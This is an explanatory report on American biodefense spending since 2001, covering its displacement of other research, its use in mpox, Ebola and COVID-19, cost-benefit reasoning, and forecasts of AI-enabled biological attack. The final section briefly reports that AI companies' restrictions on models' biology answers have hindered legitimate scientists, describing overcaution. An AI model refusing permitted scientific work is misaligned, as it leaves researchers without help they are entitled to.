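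In January 2026, GAO reviewed the evidence on this research and found that the experiments had improved scientists' understanding of how organisms infect people and spread. Specialists disagreed about how far the work had led directly to vaccines or treatments, but broadly agreed that it could be dangerous. If a few experiments with contagious organisms account for most of the risk, restricting them would probably reduce it more than closing ordinary BSL-3 laboratories. The lost benefits are harder to judge, because knowledge of how a virus spreads may become useful only years later.

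NIH is also rewriting its general safety rules, which date from the 1970s and cover only work with engineered or synthetic genetic material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes extending them to all biological hazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. The government still funds high-containment research. In November 2026, Boston University (2026) announced a five-year, $57.5 million NIH award for its laboratory, one of the two national high-containment laboratories that NIH's infectious disease institute funded after the anthrax letters.

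Most of these rules apply through federal grants, so a company or foundation that pays for its own experiments can largely avoid them. The select agent law applies to private laboratories too, but only if they hold an organism on its list.

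## What did the biodefense programmes displace, and what use were they in other outbreaks?

The biodefense programmes took less money from other medical research than many microbiologists believed in 2005, because most of the funding was new. Their value in other outbreaks was mixed. A test and a vaccine developed for smallpox helped to control mpox in 2022, but nearly all the vaccine doses had already expired. An emergency power that Congress had created for bioterrorism allowed COVID-19 vaccines to reach the public months earlier, but the federal stockpile ran short of masks in 2020 after heavy spending on anthrax.

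### The microbiologists' letter

In March 2005, Altman, Bassler and colleagues wrote in *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, NIH's director, that biodefense was drawing money and scientists away from more important diseases. The letter, signed by more than 750 microbiologists, called this "a misdirection of NIH priorities". It compared the number of grants from NIAID, NIH's infectious disease institute, before and after the anthrax attacks. The last column of the table adjusts for the second period being eight months shorter.

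| Subject of the grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in grants per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 17 times as many |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | down 16% |
| Microbes used as models in basic research | 490 | 289 | down 32% |

The signatories knew the field but also had a stake in it, since all of them had received NIH grants or helped to award them, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reports that 77 NIH staff scientists soon joined the criticism.

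NIAID rejected both the method and the conclusion in its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). Besides pointing out the unequal periods, it objected that the microbiologists had counted grants from only four review panels. Between FY2000 and FY2004, the number of panels reviewing work on bacterial physiology for NIAID rose from 21 to 30, so a project that moved to a different panel would have looked like a lost grant. NIAID published its own totals:

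| NIAID | FY2000 | FY2003 | FY2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefense budget ($ million) | 33 | 1,162 | 1,658 |
| All other research ($ million) | 1,744 | 2,445 | 2,646 |
| Biodefense project grants | 82 | 491 | 887 (estimate) |
| Other project grants | 3,168 | 3,478 | 3,280 (estimate) |

NIAID's budget for research other than biodefense grew by 52% in five years, while NIH's whole budget, also excluding biodefense, grew by 50%. NIAID's other work therefore kept pace with the rest of NIH, when it should have fallen behind if biodefense had been taking money from it. NIAID also argued that the administration had already decided to spend the extra $1.5 billion a year on biodefense research, and would otherwise have given it to the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security. If so, the microbiologists could not have had that money anyway.

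These totals do not settle the narrower complaint about basic research. NIAID reported large increases for some diseases between FY2000 and FY2004, including 105% for tuberculosis and 270% for *Salmonella*, partly because its biodefense list included organisms that cause drug-resistant tuberculosis and food poisoning. But it gave no separate figures for the harmless model organisms, where the microbiologists had found the steepest fall. The number of non-biodefense grants also fell by 6% after FY2003, which NIAID attributed to the rising cost of each grant. NIAID had the better evidence on total funding, but support for some kinds of basic microbiology may still have fallen.

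NIAID went too far, however, in saying that biodefense money "did not and will not divert resources" from other infectious disease research. In 2003, the White House budget office had made NIAID responsible for developing a new anthrax vaccine and obtaining 25 million doses. Congress took the money for this out of NIAID's budget because lawmakers did not think NIH should buy medicines, so Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, had to find $233 million elsewhere. According to Birmingham (2003), in *The growing pains of biodefense*, half of the first year's share came from AIDS and other non-biodefense research. NIAID raised the money by cutting six months from new awards.

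If the two years' shares were equal, other research lost about $58 million, or a little over 2% of its budget that year. The diversion was small, but nobody had explained why it was worthwhile. Mario Stevenson, an HIV researcher, told Birmingham that the cut would have been easier to accept if someone had shown that Americans would benefit more from an anthrax vaccine than from a cure for AIDS.

Biodefense research also produced fewer papers per dollar after 2002. *Pathogen Security* describes an analysis by Dias and colleagues that compared papers per million dollars of funding before and after that year. The figure fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. For *Klebsiella*, a common hospital bacterium that the select agent rules do not cover, it fell from 26 to 17, nearly six times the figure for anthrax. *Pathogen Security* cautions that the rules cannot explain the whole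 difference, because the analysis did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. Developing a vaccine costs more than a laboratory study and may yield few papers.

### Health departments gained capacity and then lost it

State and local health departments had more to gain from biodefense money than university scientists did, because many departments had been in decline for decades. The number of epidemiologists in public health departments more than doubled between 2001 and 2006. By 2008, every state could receive urgent disease reports at any hour, compared with 12 in 1999, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Public Health Better Armed Against Threats* (2008). The CDC counted 110 state and local laboratories able to detect biological agents in 2007, up from 83 five years earlier. The CDC's *Improving the Public Health Laboratory Infrastructure* (2007) reports that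 federal funds also paid for more than 400 laboratory workers a year.

These are the CDC's own measures of a programme it ran, and they cover equipment and staff rather than performance. The new capacity was also narrow. Sharfstein and Lurie (2023), in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, recall preparedness offices with closets full of expensive computers and communications devices while other parts of the same health departments faced yearly cuts. Lurie was writing as an insider, having led the federal preparedness office for eight years.

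Some states said that bioterrorism work was taking resources from their laboratories' routine testing. Local agencies had made a similar complaint about smallpox vaccination in 2003. *Giants on Clay Feet* (Kirchhelle 2022), a history of public health laboratories, reports that 64% of state laboratories still had too few staff in 2007, but it attributes much of the wider decline to state budget problems and rising medical costs. Sharfstein and Lurie deny that preparedness funding directly harmed other public health work. They think the mistake was assuming that health departments already had the basic staff and data systems that the emergency plans depended on.

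Federal preparedness funding then shrank. The CDC's preparedness grants fell from $918 million in FY2003 to $735 million in FY2023, or by about half after inflation, according to Trust for America's Health (2024), an advocacy group that wants the grants raised to $1 billion. Hospital preparedness funding fell from $515 million to $305 million, a 62% cut after inflation by the group's calculation. Congress again provided $735 million for the CDC's grants in both FY2025 and FY2026 (Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026)), so inflation has continued to reduce their value.

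After the 2008 financial crash, states and localities made matters worse by cutting their own budgets. Kirchhelle counts more than 44,000 jobs lost in state and local health departments between 2008 and 2010, including epidemiologist and laboratory specialist posts. Public health laboratories now depend on the CDC for 90% of their preparedness funding, about $70 million a year, according to APHL, their national association. They therefore have few other ways to keep trained staff when Congress loses interest.

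Nobody can say exactly how much readiness remains. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) found that the health department still does not collect information on whether states have the 19 capabilities in its guidance, such as large-scale testing for a new pathogen.

### Smallpox products against mpox

The mpox (formerly monkeypox) outbreak that began in the United States in May 2022 was the most direct test of the smallpox programme. The cheapest part of the programme, laboratory testing, worked at once. The CDC had already supplied public laboratories with an approved diagnostic test for the family of viruses that includes mpox. *Epidemiologic Features of the Monkeypox Outbreak and the Public Health Response* reports that 69 of these laboratories could together test about 6,000 samples a week when the outbreak began.

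By early July, five commercial companies had helped raise capacity to more than 80,000 tests a week. Laboratories had run 144,209 tests by April 2023, according to *The CDC Domestic Mpox Response*, an average of roughly 3,100 a week. The original network could therefore have handled an average week, but probably not the summer peak. Without the smallpox programme, the CDC would have had to design and distribute a new test during the outbreak, as it had done quickly for influenza in 2009 but badly for COVID-19 in 2020.

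Bavarian Nordic's smallpox vaccine, Jynneos (MVA-BN), has a more mixed record. BioShield bought it for people who cannot safely take the older kind. According to the FDA, it cannot multiply in the body, unlike the older vaccine. This mattered in 2022 because many of the men most at risk of mpox had HIV. Later observational studies found that two doses prevented roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths of cases.

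But when the outbreak began, the stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses, enough for 1,200 people. Summaries of a *New York Times* investigation differ on how many doses had expired. ASCP's *Nearly 20M Doses Of Monkeypox Vaccine Reportedly Expired In US Before Outbreak* (2022) gives about 20 million, while Becker's Hospital Review gives about 28 million, all expired by 2017. The larger figure matches the total the government had ordered by 2014, which suggests that almost all of the doses expired before anyone needed them.

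Officials had repeatedly chosen to spend money on a longer-lasting freeze-dried version instead of refilling the stock. The FDA did not approve that version until March 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *US exercises $144M option for freeze-dried mpox vaccine supply*. The decision made some sense for smallpox, since the country still had plenty of the older vaccine, but it left almost nothing for an outbreak in which doctors would be reluctant to use that vaccine.

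The government had a licensed vaccine and a manufacturer that could make more. The FDA sped up its inspection of Bavarian Nordic's plant, which allowed the release of 786,000 doses in late July (Buntz, 2022, *FDA greenlights 786,000 additional monkeypox vaccine doses*). Regulators also considered whether some expired doses were still usable. Bavarian Nordic's chief executive thought about half a million might be, according to Endpoints News' *US considers use of expired monkeypox vaccines amid rising demand for doses*.

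HHS, the federal health department, says it has invested $1.94 billion in Jynneos over two decades. Few companies would have spent so much on a safer vaccine for an eradicated disease, so Jynneos probably would not have been ready for the 2022 mpox outbreak without biodefense money. The United States also donated 60,000 doses to Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo in August and September 2024. The lasting asset was the ability to make the vaccine, as the millions of doses in storage did not help mpox patients.

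Tecovirimat, the antiviral that BioShield bought as TPOXX, was a disappointment against mpox. The FDA had approved it for smallpox on the basis of animal experiments, and doctors gave it to many mpox patients in 2022 before anyone had tested whether it helped them. In 2024, a placebo-controlled trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo found that it did not make patients' sores heal faster, and an international trial stopped enrolling patients later that year after reaching the same result. Patients in the Congolese trial, whether they received the drug or the placebo, died less often than mpox patients elsewhere in the country, which suggests that the benefit came from good hospital care.

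Without the biodefense programmes, doctors would have had no tecovirimat to give mpox patients, but most of those patients would apparently have been no worse off. The drug might still work against smallpox, particularly if patients take it very early. But the mpox trials weaken the case for relying on it, because mpox is the closest human disease to smallpox on which anyone can test it.

### Ebola

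Ebola was on the government's list of bioterrorism threats, but it also causes natural outbreaks in Africa. Biodefense money paid for early vaccine research, and Fauci and colleagues reported in 2005 that one candidate was in a human trial and another would soon follow. Yet no licensed vaccine or treatment existed in 2014, when an epidemic began in West Africa that killed more than 11,000 people. Sharfstein and Lurie recount that a few evacuated Westerners received experimental treatments, but the outbreak had largely subsided by the time researchers had agreed on vaccine trials and completed them.

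The products were available in time for the next large Ebola epidemic, in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 to 2020. Health workers gave more than 300,000 people a vaccine that originated in a Canadian government laboratory. The US Defense Department and BARDA had helped pay for its development. In a trial during that epidemic, about a third of patients given either of two new antibody treatments died, compared with half of those given an older one. BARDA had supported one of the new treatments, and NIH scientists had developed the other.

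Ebola products have almost no commercial market, so developing them required government money. Because of Canada's role, a vaccine candidate would have existed without the American biodefense programme, but it probably would not have been licensed by 2019. The 2014 epidemic was also a strong reason to fund a vaccine, even without fear of bioterrorism. Biodefense research mainly gave developers a head start, though with enough money they could have finished the work before 2014.

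### COVID-19 vaccines and tests

In October 2019, an international index of epidemic readiness ranked the United States first, with 83.5 points out of 100. More than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. Vaccines were the strongest part of the US response, and biodefense contributed to them in three ways.

One use in other outbreaks came from research. NIAID allowed its biodefense funds to be spent on studying the SARS coronavirus, and by 2005 vaccines based on the virus's spike protein had protected mice. This work later helped NIH scientists choose the spike as the target for COVID-19 vaccines. But SARS itself had frightened governments, so some of the research would have happened without the biodefense programmes.

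Biodefense contributed less to the RNA technology in the most widely used American vaccines. *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* examined 178 NIH grants, worth $1.65 billion, that began between 1997 and 2025. Of the 75 that studied viruses, 29 concerned COVID-19, 24 concerned HIV, and 22 concerned all other viruses combined. Sharfstein and Lurie also credit the search for better influenza vaccines.

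BARDA was more important. Its purchasing powers let the government back several vaccines at once and avoid repeating the mistake it made with VaxGen's anthrax vaccine, when it relied on one company. Most of the money came from emergency COVID-19 funds, but the government did not have to create an office and a legal framework during the pandemic. Pfizer took no federal money for development, only an advance order worth $1.95 billion, so at least one vaccine would probably have existed without BARDA, though there might have been fewer vaccines and they might have arrived later.

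The 2004 BioShield law made a third contribution by letting the FDA authorise products in an emergency before full approval. The FDA used this power to release the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, eight months before it fully approved any of them. Congress could have passed such a law in 2020, but regulators would have had no experience of using it. The FDA had already used the power in 2009 for an influenza test, which the CDC designed and distributed within two weeks of identifying the new virus. Kirchhelle explains that the CDC and BARDA had previously invested in a test that scientists could quickly modify for a new strain.

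In 2020, the CDC's first coronavirus test failed, and health officials could not properly track the disease for crucial weeks. State laboratories had modern equipment but too few staff to meet demand. Germany ranked lower for preparedness but expanded testing faster. Kirchhelle argues that this was partly because Germany had maintained its local health services while improving its central ones, and had brought in commercial laboratories early. A comparison of three countries cannot prove this, since leadership and luck also differed, but it is consistent with the American pattern of buying new emergency equipment while routine services declined.

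### Anthrax vaccine and masks

At the start of 2020, the Strategic National Stockpile had about 12 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that protect hospital staff, and 30 million surgical masks. Together, these were roughly 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the health department thought the country might need in a year of severe pandemic. Officials had handed out tens of millions of masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them.

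Masks would have been cheap compared with the stockpile's other purchases. For the price of its 2008 anthrax vaccine order, the CDC could have bought some 400 million respirators at about a dollar each. The government would have had to replace them every few years because they deteriorate in storage, and even that many would have run out before the end of 2020. But they would have protected hospital staff during the first months of the pandemic, when masks were hardest to find, and they would also be useful after an attack with a contagious disease.

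### Which investments proved useful elsewhere

Across these outbreaks, the most useful investments were those that people could redirect to a new disease: BARDA's contracting staff, the FDA's emergency power, laboratories linked by a common system and adaptable tests. Products for a single agent helped only if that agent or a close relative appeared in nature, as happened with Ebola, botulism and mpox. Anthrax, which accounted for about 44% of BioShield's purchases from its original fund, has not appeared in nature on a significant scale.

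Neither kind of investment was certain to work. Tecovirimat, developed for smallpox, failed against the closely related mpox virus. The CDC had the broadest mission of any of these institutions, but it could not produce a reliable coronavirus test when it was most needed. The share of civilian biodefense spending that had several stated purposes, 82%, is therefore a poor guide to how much proved useful. Both kinds of investment also needed maintenance, as health departments lost experienced staff within two years of the financial crash and the first Jynneos doses lasted only three years.

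Sharfstein and Lurie cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the US economy more than $16 trillion. Civilian biodefense cost about $79 billion from FY2001 to FY2014, or 0.5% of that. The programmes paid for themselves if they made the pandemic even 0.5% less costly, which the earlier arrival of vaccines makes plausible. But this is an argument for preparing for outbreaks in general. Spending the same money directly on pandemic preparedness, including masks, testing and permanent laboratory staff, would probably have achieved more against COVID-19 than buying anthrax products.

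## Does the absence of a large attack show that the response was wasted?

Twenty-five years without a mass-casualty biological attack do not show that the response was wasted. They are strong evidence against the most alarming forecasts of the early 2000s, but a gap that long would have been fairly likely even if the chance of an attack had been a few per cent a year. Some people think officials exaggerated the threat, some think the government prevented or deterred attacks, and some think the country was lucky. Others think the explanation matters less, because they regard the response as insurance, which can be worth buying even if the buyer never makes a claim.

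### What 25 quiet years can prove

If a large attack has the same probability p every year, independently of other years, the probability of 25 years without one is (1 − p)^25. The second column of the table gives the results. The other two show how the results change if defences stop some attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

| Yearly chance of a large attack without defences | Probability of 25 quiet years | If defences stop half of attacks | If defences stop nine-tenths |
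|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 88% | 98% |
| 5% | 28% | 53% | 88% |
| 10% | 7% | 28% | 78% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 7% | 60% |

If we set defences aside, someone who in 2001 thought the yearly chance of a large attack was equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 10% should now give the lowest figure a 69% probability, the middle one 25% and the highest 6%. Their average estimate would fall by about half, from 5.3% a year to 2.6%, which is still a serious risk.

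The strongest warnings fare much worse. In 2005 Senator Bill Frist, who had helped write the biodefense legislation, called a biological terrorist attack "inevitable" within ten years, according to Milton Leitenberg's chapter *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* (about 2009). If "inevitable" means a 90% chance over the decade, the yearly chance would be about 21%. *Terror, Security, and Money* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) gives other examples. Rudy Giuliani, mayor of New York in 2001, recalled that every security expert had expected "dozens and dozens" of attacks like those of 11 September. In 1996 the historian Walter Laqueur wrote that some terrorist groups would "almost certainly" use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future. Laqueur was arguably right, since the Islamic State later made and used mustard gas, but a forecast of "use" does not specify how many people will die.

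If the yearly threat is 10% and defences stop nine-tenths of attacks, the chance of seeing no attack is the same 78% as with a 1% threat and no defences, so we can't distinguish the two cases by counting quiet years. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows, who says a politician who supports more counterterrorism spending "can never be proven wrong", because people can take quiet years as evidence that the measures worked and an attack as evidence that the country needs more of them. To tell which case we were in, we need to look at what would-be attackers were doing.

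### The case that officials exaggerated the threat

If the threat was exaggerated, we would expect few serious attempts and little skill behind them. The public record largely fits this. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found 123 biological events involving ideologically motivated groups or individuals worldwide from 1990 to 2020, which killed 19 people and injured 59. Its database relies on public sources, so it would miss a plot that intelligence agencies stopped in secret.

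The most common agent was ricin, a poison from castor beans, with 51 of the events. Peter Bergen, who reviewed the history for the Combating Terrorism Center in September 2026, describes ricin cases in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025, in which none of the suspects deployed a weapon.

Money and territory did not help much either. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with hundreds of millions of dollars and its own scientists, obtained only a harmless strain of anthrax used to make vaccines. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, but its chemical weapons were chlorine and weak mustard gas.

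Leitenberg's most important argument is that officials confused vulnerability with threat. A vulnerability assessment estimates what would happen if a skilled attacker released smallpox in an American city, while a threat assessment evaluates whether any such attacker exists. He thought the government had plenty of vulnerability assessments but almost no intelligence on which to base a threat assessment. The scenarios also relied on pessimistic assumptions. Dark Winter, a 2001 smallpox exercise that Leitenberg says influenced Vice President Cheney, assumed that each patient would infect ten others, about three times the historical average, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006).

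The alarm may even have encouraged al-Qaeda. In an April 1999 message, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program*, suggest he may have meant William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who in 1997 held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. George Tenet, who ran the CIA, instead thought Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack had prompted al-Qaeda's interest.

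The Carnegie Endowment also quotes an earlier report in which Leitenberg said the risk had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated". The evidence that the exaggeration was deliberate is weaker. Agencies and contractors gained from the alarm, but officials who had just failed to foresee the hijackings also had honest reasons to assume the worst. The incompetence of terrorist groups is also little reassurance about the threat from a trained scientist acting alone, which is what the Justice Department believes the anthrax mailer was.

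### Prevention, deterrence and luck

If prevention explains the absence of a large attack, investigators should have found people getting close to a usable weapon. Al-Qaeda's anthrax project is the best candidate. According to Pita and Gunaratna, it began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Rauf Ahmed, its first scientist, failed to obtain a dangerous strain and complained about money, and Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree. The American-led invasion forced Sufaat out of his Kandahar laboratory in late 2001. He then tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but a microbiologist there refused to help, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December.

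Harmouch, in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, thinks relentless pressure of this kind is why al-Qaeda never carried out such an attack on the United States. She quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who credits "the work of the USG, particularly CIA and NSA". Morell was judging his own agency, however, and most of the plots Harmouch lists were chemical or radiological. She also writes that al-Qaeda obtained anthrax strains, but Leitenberg says it never acquired a dangerous one. Pita and Gunaratna's account of Ahmed, based partly on interviews with members of the intelligence service that questioned him, supports Leitenberg's claim, at least for Ahmed's own efforts.

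Even if Harmouch is right, most of the credit belongs to soldiers, spies and police, whose work is not counted in the biodefense totals. The invasion and the arrests also came before the government had spent most of the new biodefense money. Michael Sheehan, a former head of counterterrorism for the New York police, similarly believed that the important successes in homeland security since 2001 had come from capacity the country already had.

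American intelligence coverage of Afghanistan deteriorated after US troops left in 2021, as Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, admitted in 2023. If Harmouch is right that pressure held al-Qaeda back, serious attempts should now become more common. Five years is too short to tell whether they have, especially with a group that hides such work.

There is less evidence for deterrence. The best evidence would be a captured document or a defector's account showing that a group gave up a biological plan because American defences would have defeated it. Mauroni (2021), in *Addressing Biocrises After COVID-19*, cites no such case and doubts that defences could have this effect. To be deterred, an attacker would have to believe an attack would fail, but there are many possible agents and hundreds of unprotected cities, and regulators had approved vaccines against only two of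 the ten leading biological warfare agents. Mauroni sees vaccines and drugs as ways to limit casualties after deterrence fails. He thinks the threat of retaliation can deter governments and some terrorists, but the United States could already threaten retaliation long before 2001.

Luck is harder to dismiss, because there have been so few serious attempts. If Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and the anthrax mailer had each had a 20% chance of causing mass casualties, there would still have been a 51% chance that all three would fail. Repeated failure suggests that causing mass casualties this way is difficult, but three cases are too few to show how difficult. Some outcomes also depended on one person's choice, such as the Indonesian microbiologist's refusal.

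### How many deaths the spending had to prevent

Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, an engineer, propose a simple test for security spending:

benefit = chance of a successful attack × losses from the attack × share of the risk removed

They applied it to the whole increase in domestic security spending after 2001, about $75 billion a year. Assuming generously that the extra spending removed 45% of the risk, they found that it would have had to stop 1,667 attacks a year like the failed 2010 Times Square car bombing to justify its cost. The same method can be used for biodefense, but the threshold would be different because biodefense cost far less and was meant to counter far larger attacks.

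Civilian biodefense funding totalled $78.8 billion over 14 years, or about $5.6 billion a year, compared with about $1 billion a year for programmes that served biodefense alone. Mueller and Stewart value 500 road deaths at $3.2 billion, which is $6.4 million per life. At that value, the full budget had to prevent about 880 deaths a year to break even, and the narrower one about 155. The original risk must have been larger still if the programmes removed only a small share of it and broke even.

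| Share of risk removed | Expected deaths a year without the programmes: full budget | Biodefense alone | Yearly chance of an attack killing 100,000: full budget | Biodefense alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1,950 | 345 | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 4,400 | 780 | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 8,800 | 1,550 | 8.8% | 1.6% |

The thresholds for the full budget are too high because they omit benefits in natural outbreaks. Counting economic losses, which none of the figures include, would also lower the thresholds.

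Nobody knows which row is right. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, knew of no quantitative study of how far American health security spending had reduced the chance of an attack or a pandemic. Their 20% figure comes from a World Bank estimate of how many pandemics better health systems around the world would prevent. An average of 45% looks too high for the American programmes. The stockpile might save many lives if officials quickly recognised an anthrax or smallpox attack, but it would do little if attackers chose an agent for which the government had bought nothing.

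The 25 years without a large attack are more informative about whether preventing deaths from attacks could justify the full budget. Suppose the programmes stopped a fifth of all attacks, and each attack would kill 10,000 people. To justify the budget, the yearly chance of an attack would have to be at least 44% without the programmes and 35% with them. At 35% a year, the probability of 25 years without an attack is about 1 in 50,000. If each attack would kill 100,000 people, the yearly chance with the programmes need only be 3.5%, and the probability of 25 years without an attack is 41%. Preventing deaths from attacks could therefore justify the full budget only if the danger came mainly from very large attacks, and 25 years without one is little evidence of how likely they are.

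Millett and Snyder-Beattie make the best case for biosecurity spending, which is that rare, enormous attacks account for most of the expected deaths. In past data on chemical and biological terrorism, an attack that killed ten times as many people was only about a third as likely. Assuming one attack a year, this pattern implies an attack that kills at least 10,000 people about once a century and one that kills at least 100 about once a decade. At that rate, the probability of going 31 years without an attack that kills at least 100 people would be about 4%, yet Tin and colleagues found only 19 deaths from biological attacks over a period of that length. One attack a year is therefore probably too high a rate for biological terrorism, although the largest attacks could still account for most of the expected deaths at a lower rate.

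"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" estimates the cost of saving lives by spending $250 billion on health systems worldwide over a century. For attacks killing tens of thousands, each year of life saved would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million. The worst case the paper considers is human extinction. If the same spending reduced that risk by 1%, and future generations count equally, each year of life saved would cost between about 12 cents and $1,600.

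The estimated value for money depends heavily on counting those future people. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discount future benefits by 5% a year, their two more conservative models give a cost of at least $190,000 per year of life saved, more than the $100,000 that rich countries typically accept for health care. Only the estimate from an informal survey of conference participants, which they describe as probably unreliable, stays below that level. They recommend more research before governments commit large sums. They also favour treatments and tests that work against many diseases, so their argument offers little support for buying millions of doses of anthrax vaccine.

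Mueller and Stewart would object to reasoning from the worst imaginable case, because it can justify almost any expense when nobody has to estimate how likely that case is. They searched the Department of Homeland Security's publications and found no estimate of the likelihood of an attack beyond words such as "high" and "persistent". Their objection applies more to the officials who spent the money than to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who give probabilities.

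### Judging the decision by what was known

The absence of a large attack does not show that the biodefense money was wasted, just as fire insurance is not a waste merely because the house is still standing. Nor would an attack have shown that the money was well spent, since an overpriced policy is a bad purchase even if the house burns down. A fair judgment depends on what officials knew, or could have found out, when they spent the money.

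In late 2001 the anthrax mailer was still at large, and officials soon learned of al-Qaeda's anthrax project. A rapid increase in spending was a reasonable response to that evidence.

The case for continuing to spend at the same level for the same reasons weakened after inspectors found no biological weapons in Iraq and the FBI blamed an American scientist for the anthrax letters. In December 2008 a commission set up by Congress also accepted that terrorists' biological capabilities were "rudimentary". The danger remained, but these findings were reasons to spend relatively more on guarding laboratories and less on defenses against the agents that officials had feared in 2001. CSBA's advice to prepare anyway, in case terrorists became more capable, is a reason to spend something on preparation, but it doesn't establish how much.

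Individual purchases are easier to judge than the total. The 2004 order for VaxGen's anthrax vaccine was a poor decision whether or not an attack followed, because the government's own scientists had said it was too early to buy. The $428 million order for smallpox vaccine in November 2001 was a much better one. If saving a life is valued at $6.4 million, the order had to save an average of 67 lives to justify its price, before counting storage and replacement. A 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing 67,000 deaths would have been enough, and the vaccine could not injure anyone while it was in storage.

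## What do forecasts of AI-enabled biological attack say, and what has been done about them?

Unlike the officials who planned the smallpox campaign, people who warn about AI and biology have published probabilities. In the largest survey of specialists, released in July 2025, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, at least one of which it already had. In 2025 trials, AI greatly improved novices' answers to biology questions but had little effect on their success in a laboratory. AI companies have nevertheless restricted what their best models will do in biology, which has visibly hindered legitimate scientists. In early 2026, US law still did not require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check what they were selling or to whom.

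### The 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the risk for 2028, and then again assuming that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, had reached one of 13 abilities. The table gives the main results for the experts. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

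| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on DNA orders | 0.4% |

Each of these epidemics would kill at least 100,000 people, so a rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

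The troubleshooting test measures the ability to work out what has gone wrong in virology experiments, which people usually learn from years of lab work. Most participants thought AI would not match the best team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched that team by April 2025. AI had probably also achieved a second ability on the list, performing strongly on long written questions about biological threats. Nobody has shown that AI can enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus.

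A later survey suggests that experts do not now put the risk at 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists several months after o3 had passed the test. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. These were different participants from the first group, and some may not have known about o3's result. The first group may also have given a higher figure because they had been asked to imagine a surprise. Someone who expects AI to pass a test in the 2030s may take an early pass as a sign that AI is advancing quickly in every respect, including in ways that matter more than the test.

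The participants in the later survey disagreed widely. A quarter put the annual risk at 0.005% or less, which is at most one such outbreak in 20,000 years, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least one a century. The median does not show this 200-fold difference. The estimates covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases, so the chance of an attack alone must be lower.

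The similarity between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts in the July 2025 study was unusual. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did. The exception was natural pandemics, for which the superforecasters' median was slightly higher (1% compared with 0.85%).

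### Turning a test result into a risk estimate

A survey gives a probability without showing how anyone arrived at it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to lay out the steps for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model multiplies six quantities:

people of a given type × share able to make the virus × share who get past the police and other defences × share who try in a given year × chance that the release becomes an epidemic × deaths

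Righetti runs the calculation separately for biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, for science and engineering graduates, and for everyone else. The graduates illustrate how AI changes the result. Righetti estimates that there are about 20 million graduates, that 1% of them could make a virus as complex as influenza, and that 0.03 per million of those capable people would try each year. That gives 200,000 capable people and about one attempt every 170 years, including attempts that would be stopped.

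If AI could teach laboratory skills and help plan an attack, the capable share would rise to 11% and the share who try would double. There would then be 2.2 million capable people and an attempt about every eight years. On these rounded figures, graduates would go from making about a third of all attempts to more than two-thirds, overtaking the trained biologists.

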